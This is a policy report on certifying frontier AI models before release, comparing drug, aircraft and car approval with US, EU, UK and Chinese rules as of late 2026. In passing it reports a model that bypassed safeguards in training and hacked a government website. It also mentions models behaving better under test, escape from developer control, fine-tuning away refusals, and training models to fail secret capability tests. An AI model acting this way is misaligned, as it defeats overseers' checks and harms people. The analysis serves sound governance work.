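# Certifying frontier AI models before release: designing institutions that work across borders

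## What pre-market certification means and what exists for AI today

Pre-market certification means checking a product against set requirements before it reaches the market. Governments apply it to medicines, aircraft, cars and many medical devices, and they similarly require banks to get a licence before taking deposits. Since 2023 some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies have argued that the most capable AI models should go through a comparable check. As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom required an authority's approval before a model's release. China came closer by requiring AI services open to the public to be registered. In June, the US government twice restricted access to new models, without any statute written for that purpose.

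### The vocabulary, using a car

To sell a new car model in the European Union, a manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A testing organisation designated by the state checks the car's brakes, lights, emissions and crash safety. If the results meet the rules, the authority grants a type approval, which covers every car of that design. This is an *approval* in the strict sense, meaning a legally binding decision by an authority that is required before anyone may release the product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for bringing such a regime to AI, adds that the regulator bases its approval on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety, and that in some industries a firm cannot even develop the product without approval.

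*Certification* is a formal statement by an authority or authorised body that a product or developer meets set requirements. It may or may not be a condition of release. In the United States, the carmaker declares, on its own responsibility, that the car meets federal safety standards, and no official has to agree before the sale. People call this self-certification, though the company is certifying its own product. Federal staff set national standards, crash cars with dummies inside and publish the data, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé.

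Under *licensing of a developer*, the permission applies to the company. Carmaking has only a mild version of this. Before the German authority approves a design, it checks that the manufacturer can make later cars match it. The full version exists in banking, where the supervisor authorises the bank and lets it decide on individual loans.

*Pre-release review* is any examination by outsiders before release, whether or not they can block the release. It includes the official tests on the car, but it would also include a crash test run by a consumer organisation a month before launch. If the organisation published a poor score, the manufacturer could still launch the car. Most outside testing of AI models in the US and Britain is closer to the consumer organisation's test.

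*Ongoing supervision* is the monitoring, inspection and enforcement that follow release. For example, authorities retest cars already on sale and order recalls. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the usual example of why this is needed. They held valid approvals, but their software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran.

### How a frontier model differs from a drug or an aircraft

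A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training on enormous amounts of data. According to figures in *Certified Safe*, training at this level already cost over $100 million in 2024. Few firms can do it, so a regulator would have few products to examine, which favours product approval. Other features of these models weaken the comparison with drugs and aircraft.

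A model's weights are a single computer file, so anyone who obtains the file has the trained model without paying to train it. Copying also makes a model harder to recall than a drug. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, an American company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a liquid medicine for strep throat, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine turned out to contain a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained, but by then more than 100 people had died. Inspectors could not complete a similar recall of published model weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

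Customs officers can stop a medicine at the border, but users anywhere can reach a frontier model over the internet while it stays in one data centre. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic announced it could not block only foreigners at short notice and had disabled both models for all users worldwide. The order therefore cut off Americans as well, and hospitals or banks in third countries had no say in it. The episode probably exaggerates the technical difficulty of restricting access, because the order was based on nationality, and a developer can block a whole country far more easily than it can verify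 each user's nationality. Still, one government's decision affected users everywhere within hours or days, which seldom happens with a medicine.

AI models also change faster than aircraft or drugs. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, and FDA experts have six to ten months to decide on a new drug after years of trials. AI developers release new versions several times a year and adjust the ones already in use, so a certificate can describe a version that customers no longer get. A US bill of November 2026, the American AI Security Act, tries to address this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to submit a model before its first release and again after substantial modifications, and that the review would normally last 30 days.

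The hardest difference may be purpose. A drug application names the disease to be treated, and an aircraft is built to fly. Frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) notes in *Guardrails for growth*. The EU's initial approach was to regulate by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk and puts CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring in the high-risk group. A single frontier model can do all three and also write software exploits, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Anyone who certifies such a model as safe has to specify which uses and which kinds of misuse the certificate covers. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, counts two parts of this problem among its five major challenges: writing a list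 of requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready, and devising experiments that reliably show the model meets each one.

### Three questions behind one word

People who call for "certified" AI may want to know whether a model should be allowed to be released, whether its developer is fit to build it, or whether a country's oversight is good enough for others to rely on. Each question requires different evidence and is best judged by a different body.

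Aircraft certification deals with the question about the model. A manufacturer proposes a design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the two sides agree on which ground and flight tests will show that it is airworthy, and the FAA approves the design for production once it has verified the results. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would apply the idea to AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, with approval required before release. "Licensing" there means a licence for each model, which shows how inconsistently these terms are used.

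Judging whether a developer is fit means examining its security, staff, internal controls and candour. One reason to do this is that a model can cause damage before it is released. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, mentions an OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A certificate issued at release could not have prevented that. *Certified Safe* proposes a Training Authorization, which a firm would have to obtain before it starts training, based on its plans, its estimates of what the model will be able to do, and verified security measures. Because the model does not exist at that stage, the regulator would be judging the firm.

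Existing checks on developers are much lighter than that. Six companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and set a target of 31 January 2027 for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. Illinois will have annual independent audits from 2028, according to a summary of the lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey of US rules. These are audits of companies, and permission to build a model does not depend on them.

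A government without its own AI testers may have to decide whether to trust another country's. In aviation, the FAA rates foreign authorities against international standards, and airlines from a country that falls short cannot add services to the United States. No government appears to rate AI oversight this way. Such a rating would have to consider things like the testing body's funding, independence and openness, and the American body would raise questions on all three. An Associated Press story published by América TeVé puts the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head. It abruptly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems operate, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said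 that a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings will be softened to suit the industry, while others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding.

### What exists in December 2026

Formally, the United States has only a voluntary review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities and states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI". The administration finalised the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models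 remains hidden* reports that it has not published them.

In practice, the process has been less voluntary. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order. Two weeks later, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after about three weeks. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That reading fits the government's actions in June better than it fits the text of the order, and the legal basis for Commerce's controls is shaky. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had long not treated remote access to software as an export, citing advisory opinions from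 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the proposals under discussion in early December had not become law. Three of them would let the government block a dangerous model.

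Britain's testers are better funded but have even less power. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before release, and in October the government promised it a further £120 million. But the institute has no legal right to see any of these models. No statute governs frontier AI in Britain, and the institute depends on developers' cooperation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a summary of the committee's report. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether it has met it. American carmakers also certify their own products, but they have to meet federal standards.

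The committee's report of 18 November listed ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models, have safety claims independently verified and halt a dangerous deployment. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, prohibit deployment or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country accepts, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The government has not gone that far. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street statement from the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

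The companies' goodwill may not be enough either. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British statute could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but it could not oblige the US government to let the model leave the country for testing. If it refused, Britain's remaining sanction would be to do without the model.

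The table's American and British rows describe the situation in early December 2026. The EU row is based on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Chinese row on the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023.

| Jurisdiction | Is there a pre-release review? | Is it binding? | Who runs it? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, for models with advanced cyber capabilities | No | Federal agencies; the National Security Agency decides which models count | Not under the June order; Commerce restricted two Anthropic models through export controls |
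| European Union | No official review; developers evaluate their own models and report to the AI Office | The developers' duties are binding | The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance | No approval step; the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China | Yes, for public generative AI services able to influence opinion | Yes | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices | Yes, by withholding registration of the service |
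| United Kingdom | Yes, where the developer agrees | No | AI Security Institute | No |

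## Deciding whether models should need approval before release

The United States, the European Union and Britain don't require AI models to be approved before release, but some prominent people want such a requirement. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). According to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, Hinton noted that convincing the FDA that a new drug is safe can cost about a billion dollars, and he called such procedures the minimum for AI. Whether he is right depends on what approval would achieve that lighter rules would not, and on how much it would cost.

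### What approval would add

Some harm is irreversible, since nobody can recall published model weights and compensation cannot undo a death. In the United States, regulators usually act on AI only after a journalist, researcher or whistleblower has exposed a problem. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It objects that relying on such exposure leaves the hardest work to people with few resources, and that enforcement often comes too late to repair the damage.

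Developers also know more about their models than buyers do. A hospital can try a model before paying for it, but it cannot see the training data or the safety tests that went badly, and the developer has little reason to show them. Drug buyers were once in a similar position. The AI Now Institute cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

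The FDA gave drug companies a reason to run trials by controlling entry to the market. A company cannot sell a new drug without trial results, so it pays for trials and has to prove that the drug is safe before the public takes it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that the regulator usually demands more proof than a company would demand of itself, so the company tests more. They also explain that drug companies make more profit from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers, which release new models several times a year, would probably feel the same pressure.

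Companies are under less pressure to study a product once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Fines may not restore that pressure, because the largest technology companies can budget for them.

The argument about evidence is the strongest of these, because it holds even if the regulator rarely refuses a model. Yet when the AI Now Institute asked its workshop whether AI needs an FDA, many participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form." Reviewers could judge AI that reads X-rays much as the FDA judges a drug, but a general-purpose model has no single use to judge. They also can't easily weigh its benefits against its dangers, as the FDA does, because developers seldom make specific claims that anyone could test. A regulator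 of frontier models would probably have to examine only the dangers.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product and then use the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that people tend to take for granted. Everyone can tell what the product is and who makes it. Scientists know how to measure the main risks, and a company would struggle to develop and sell a drug in secret. Frontier AI meets these conditions less well.

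The results of a drug's trials all concern the same molecule. AI models are harder to define, which changes how approval should be designed but does not rule it out. A customer can train a model further on new data (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change can make the model more dangerous, and the regulator then has to decide whether the result is a new product. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, explains that too broad a definition would give reviewers so many models to examine that they miss dangerous ones, while too narrow a definition would let some dangerous models escape review. He suggests developing tests for a standard set of base models and adapting them to variants.

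Few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but a thief could start using a stolen AI model straight away, even if the regulator had refused to approve it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs, or the data centres that host them, should need approval too.

Deep uncertainty about harm is a more serious problem. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. With AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, and they have decades of records on how often this happens and how badly. Carpenter illustrates the difference with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm up to time *t* is:

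X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of accidents so far and each Y is the harm from one accident. Researchers can estimate both from patients for liver damage, but they have no past cases from which to estimate either for a model that helps someone release a bioweapon.

Testing only partly fills the gap. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that supervisors run on financial institutions, and point out that testers tend to test for problems they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

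This means no regulator could honestly certify that a model's overall risk of causing a catastrophe is below some number. But it could still check for particular dangers, such as whether the model can carry out a cyberattack unaided or how easily users can persuade it to bypass its safeguards. Carpenter raises the possibility that such checks could work like the FDA's surrogate endpoints. In some cancer trials, for example, the agency accepts evidence that a tumour has shrunk without waiting to see how long patients live. One weakness of the analogy is that researchers can later find out whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but nobody has a set of AI catastrophes to check a test against.

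AI risks can also spread. A harmful pill mainly injures the patients who take it, whereas a dangerous model can injure people who never used it, in countries that never approved it. Testers who examine one model at a time may miss harm that arises when several interact. And if one country has strict rules, developers may move to another. For these reasons, Carpenter and Ezell consider common minimum rules far more important for AI than for drugs. Strict countries do not always lose out, however. Europe long had looser drug approval than the United States but moved towards the American standard. Because risks spread, one country's approval cannot protect it completely, but approval in the few countries where frontier developers work would still cover the models they build.

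Approval could fail entirely if developers could build dangerous models cheaply and in secret, because a regulator cannot refuse a model it does not know about. For now, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that authorities could probably detect it, and only a few companies can pay for it. If small labs could build equally dangerous models cheaply, approval would mainly bind the developers who chose to comply. Carpenter and Ezell name the two greatest obstacles as enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They also stress that they have not shown approval to be impossible, since policy or changes in the industry could still create the conditions it needs.

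Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules first, as the United States did with drugs. From 1906 the government could inspect medicines and remove them after they had gone on sale. It began requiring approval before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Both requirements followed disasters, however, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape.

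### The opponents' case

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. The White House soon softened his remarks, but opponents of approval had already begun to respond.

One of the main objections to requiring approval is that delay also kills people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays. It credits the estimate only to "experts", which makes it hard to check, but the incentive it describes is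 believable. Officials get blamed when a drug they approved does harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. The essay also says a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

Most of those years go into research and trials, not the FDA's final review. The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act would be shorter still, and customers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Caution can also save lives. The FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in countries that allowed it. But the tests a developer has to run before the 30-day review could take much longer, and Carpenter and Ezell regard such testing as the main burden of approval. The beta-blocker story is therefore a good argument against a long list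 of compulsory tests, but a weaker one against a short review for a few severe dangers.

Opponents also expect governments to misuse the power to approve models. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once a company needs permission to release a product. He says Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects a regulator to punish companies that have fallen out of political favour.

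The US government restricted Anthropic's models and slowed an OpenAI release in the summer without any approval law. The Cato Institute thinks this informal system is in some ways worse than formal licensing. Under a statute, officials would have to publish their reasons and allow appeals, and Congress would limit their power. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who also find this kind of presidential intervention less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. The Cato Institute still opposes FDA-style approval and wants a narrower law that applies only to significant risks.

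Even if a statute governs approval, an official can punish a company just by asking for more data. A statute would still probably reduce misuse in a country whose government already intervenes informally. In a country whose government does not, requiring approval would give officials a new way to pressure companies.

The third complaint is that approval protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and a late launch, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers often cannot. The AI Now Institute, which is far more sympathetic to regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition between drug companies. A law can limit the damage by covering only frontier models, because a company that can pay to train one can probably afford a review. This would spare most start-ups, though not one trying to build its first frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that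 approval works best in an industry with few firms, so a regulator could come to depend on the concentration that its rules reinforce.

Finally, opponents argue that requiring approval would restrict speech. Castro compares AI models to publications. American law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication rather than requiring the government's permission beforehand. Even the much narrower rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. The FDA's rules apply when a product is marketed, but the AI Now Institute suggests that a requirement triggered by its sale may be legally safer. A review of whether a model can break into computers would also be easier to defend than a review of the opinions in its answers. American courts could strike down a broad approval law, though how they would rule is uncertain. The objection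 has less force in Europe and Britain because it rests on the US Constitution.

### Disclosure, audits and liability

Governments can combine approval with other rules. Drug companies, for example, need approval and can still be sued. But if lighter rules would prevent most of the harm on their own, approval may not be worth the added burden. The main difference is that approval keeps a model off the market until the authorities act, while the alternatives let the developer release it unless they intervene.

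California chose disclosure when it passed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Disclosure causes little delay, and the AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style record-keeping alone would be a large improvement, because auditors and enforcement agencies could use the records later. But people who learn of a danger from the disclosures cannot stop the release, and job applicants cannot easily refuse to let an employer screen them with a model, however much they know about it.

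In an audit, outsiders check a developer's claims. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes one audit scheme, in a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers in October 2026. Evaluators on a Commerce Department register would examine AI companies and report any imminent threat within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. The threat would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

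This avoids delaying every model, but it puts the burden of proof on the government. A developer could release a model that its auditor considered dangerous unless officials persuaded a judge in time. Audits, like approval, also require someone to set the criteria and someone to decide whether a model is safe enough. Lorica (2026), who is wary of new regulation, asks who would do each under a related proposal in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*.

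Under liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) reports that senators from both parties are discussing a federal duty of care for frontier developers, aimed at catastrophic risks. The analyst Alan Al-Qareh, interviewed by Sky News Arabia, would go further and make developers buy insurance, so that independent insurers would assess how safe their models are. Liability can cover harms that no regulator thought to test for. But victims would have to show that a particular model caused their loss, which the AI Now Institute considers a significant barrier. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance. And insurers would need the same probabilities that regulators lack, so deep uncertainty weakens Al-Qareh's alternative too.

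Disclosure and liability look adequate for harms that courts can trace and money can repair, such as bad financial advice. The case for requiring approval is much stronger when the harm would be too large to compensate and a test can detect the danger before release.

### A break-even calculation

A simple sum shows how these considerations pull against each other. Suppose that reviewing a model costs society $1bn in delay, that a dangerous model would cause $100bn of harm, and that reviewers catch half of the dangerous models. All the figures in this example are invented. If *p* is the chance that a given model is dangerous, review prevents harm worth *p* × 0.5 × $100bn on average. That equals the $1bn cost when *p* is 2%, so review pays if the chance is higher. In general:

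Break-even chance = cost of delay ÷ (share caught × harm)

| Invented case | Cost of delay | Harm | Share caught | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1bn | $100bn | 50% | 2% |
| Longer review | $5bn | $100bn | 50% | 10% |
| Shorter review | $0.2bn | $100bn | 50% | 0.4% |
| Worse tests | $1bn | $100bn | 10% | 10% |
| Better tests | $1bn | $100bn | 90% | 1.1% |
| Smaller harm | $1bn | $10bn | 50% | 20% |
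| Larger harm | $1bn | $1,000bn | 50% | 0.2% |

Two people can agree entirely on the method for deciding whether models should need review and still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who expects a dangerous model to cause $10bn of harm and thinks reviewers would catch only one dangerous model in ten should oppose review even if nearly every model is dangerous. Someone who expects $1,000bn of harm and trusts the tests should support review even if only one model in several hundred is dangerous.

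With the starting figures for delay and detection, review cannot be worth its cost if the harm is below $2bn. Anthropic's draft bill can still reasonably set a threshold of $1bn, because a judge would suspend only a model that an evaluator had already flagged, whereas a general review also delays safe models.

The calculation leaves out several factors that would weaken the case for approval. If voluntary testing already catches 30% of dangerous models, compulsory review adds only 20 percentage points, and the break-even chance rises from 2% to 5%. If reviewers wrongly block 5% of safe models, at a further cost of $10bn each, it rises from 2% to about 3%. Castro expects foreign and open-weight models to remain available whatever the United States does, and if they would cause half of the harm anyway, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 4%.

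Other factors missing from the sum favour approval. Developers might make their models safer because they know a review is coming, and the evidence they produce for it could help other researchers. The sum also gives a 1% chance of losing $100bn the same weight as a certain loss of $1bn. Many people would pay extra to avoid the first, especially if the loss included lives.

*p* is the hardest input to estimate, for the reasons Carpenter gives, but an official only needs to know whether it is above or below the break-even chance. Suppose experts' estimates range from 0.5% to 10%. A threshold of 2% falls inside that range, so the calculation is inconclusive. A faster review with better tests, costing $0.2bn and catching 90% of dangerous models, would lower the threshold to about 0.2%, so even the most optimistic of those experts should support it.

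## Defining what is certified and what triggers a review

A government that wants frontier models reviewed has to specify what the certificate covers and set a trigger, which is a test developers can use to determine which models need a review. If it gets either wrong, a dangerous model can reach the public unreviewed.

### Weights, system or developer

In June, the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) describes Fable as a public version of Mythos with safeguards. Safeguards can include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters that block some questions and answers. A regulator that certifies a model's weights would examine what the model can do without the filters, and might reach the same verdict on Mythos and Fable. If the regulator instead certified the deployed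 system, it would examine what customers can get out of it, and might approve only Fable.

Weights are easier to identify than the product built on them, because a regulator can check whether two files are identical. But certifying the weights provides little information about the product. A capable model may be safe to sell with good filters, and a regulator that looked only at the weights might refuse to certify it.

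Certifying the system avoids this, but the certificate gives little assurance about the model when it runs without its safeguards. Anyone who steals the weights can run them without filters, and so can the developer's own staff. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, therefore calls for developers to protect their weights and training infrastructure as well as test their models. Customers also combine models, and De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together, which a review of one system would miss.

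Certifying the developer covers security, internal use and every model the company makes. New York will have a very light version from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement, renewed every two years, lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Officials don't use it to judge whether the company is fit to build the model. Even under a demanding version, a careful company could still produce a dangerous model, just as a well-run drug company can produce a harmful drug.

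Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, make the choice harder. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such training typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. The EU treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model would normally take far less than that.

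Nobody can recall the published file either, so a certificate for the system is close to useless for open models. Reviewers would have to examine the weights and assume that users will remove the safeguards. Ideally, reviewers would first try to remove them themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that open-source developers can be exempt from some documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the dangers specific to the most advanced models.

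What the regulator certifies should depend on how the developer releases the model. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the regulator can certify the system, as long as someone also checks the developer's security. For an open-weight model, the regulator has to certify the weights.

### Training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value. Choosing one means compromising between what lawmakers worry about and what anyone can measure. Most AI laws measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while training a model. Engineers often estimate it as:

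Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes during training. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Under EU law, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose models cross either threshold must assess risks or publish information, but they do not need approval.

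Compute does well on the practical tests that California has set for its own threshold. In its annual review under the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether outsiders can verify this, and whether the rule is simple. Developers book computing power far in advance, so they can usually predict how much they will use. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, EU developers are expected to notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it.

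Compute is only a rough measure of danger, and developers can exploit this. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that has already been trained, or letting the model do far more computation when it answers. California limits the first by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the total. But *Beyond Training* found no existing threshold that imposes duties based on the computation a model uses while answering.

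Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's output. The small model can end up with similar abilities at much lower cost. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra. The amended Act has no such clause.

Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *r*, the time until a capability needs only a tenth of today's compute is:

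Years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end of the range, or in seven months at the fast end. If progress continued until an ordinary graphics card could train a dangerous model, a compute threshold would be unworkable.

Meanwhile, developers keep building bigger models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A legislature would have to raise its threshold to cover only the frontier but lower it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

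EU law provides ways to correct some of these errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the Legislature to make, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

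### Company size

California, New York and Illinois set thresholds for both compute and revenue. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁶ operations is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms both figures for Illinois. In California and New York, smaller developers of frontier models have to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but only large ones have to publish a safety framework. New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment that replaced this definition with California's revenue test.

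Revenue is easy to audit and indicates who can afford the paperwork, but it is a much weaker measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. The rule on affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, but an investor that doesn't control the start-up is not an affiliate. A company can also delay its sales to stay below the threshold. Even without such tactics, a developer that first earns $600 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

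Anthropic proposes to cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that fall below the revenue threshold. Counting only AI revenue would exclude a large retailer or carmaker with a small AI team. The state laws could treat such a company as a large developer if it trained one big enough model. Companies would still have some room to decide which costs they label as AI research.

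Anthropic would adjust its revenue figure for inflation, but cheaper training is the more serious problem. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Although a developer's size is a reasonable basis for deciding how much paperwork it should do, it is a poor basis for deciding whether anyone should examine its model.

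### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on whether a model has dangerous abilities. The June executive order, for example, relies on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that giving the government early access is voluntary, but that developers cannot opt out of the National Security Agency's assessment and may never learn the result.

A trigger based on capability could catch a small model that a compute threshold misses. But nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists, and a developer cannot predict the outcome of a secret test. De Mooy wants developers to be able to tell, before a training run ends, whether their model will need review. She cites US export controls on encryption, for which the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

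Publishing the categories of ability that count would give developers some warning, but publishing the test questions would make cheating easier. A developer could train its model to fail those questions while leaving its hacking skills largely intact. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a developer from submitting an early, weaker version of the model.

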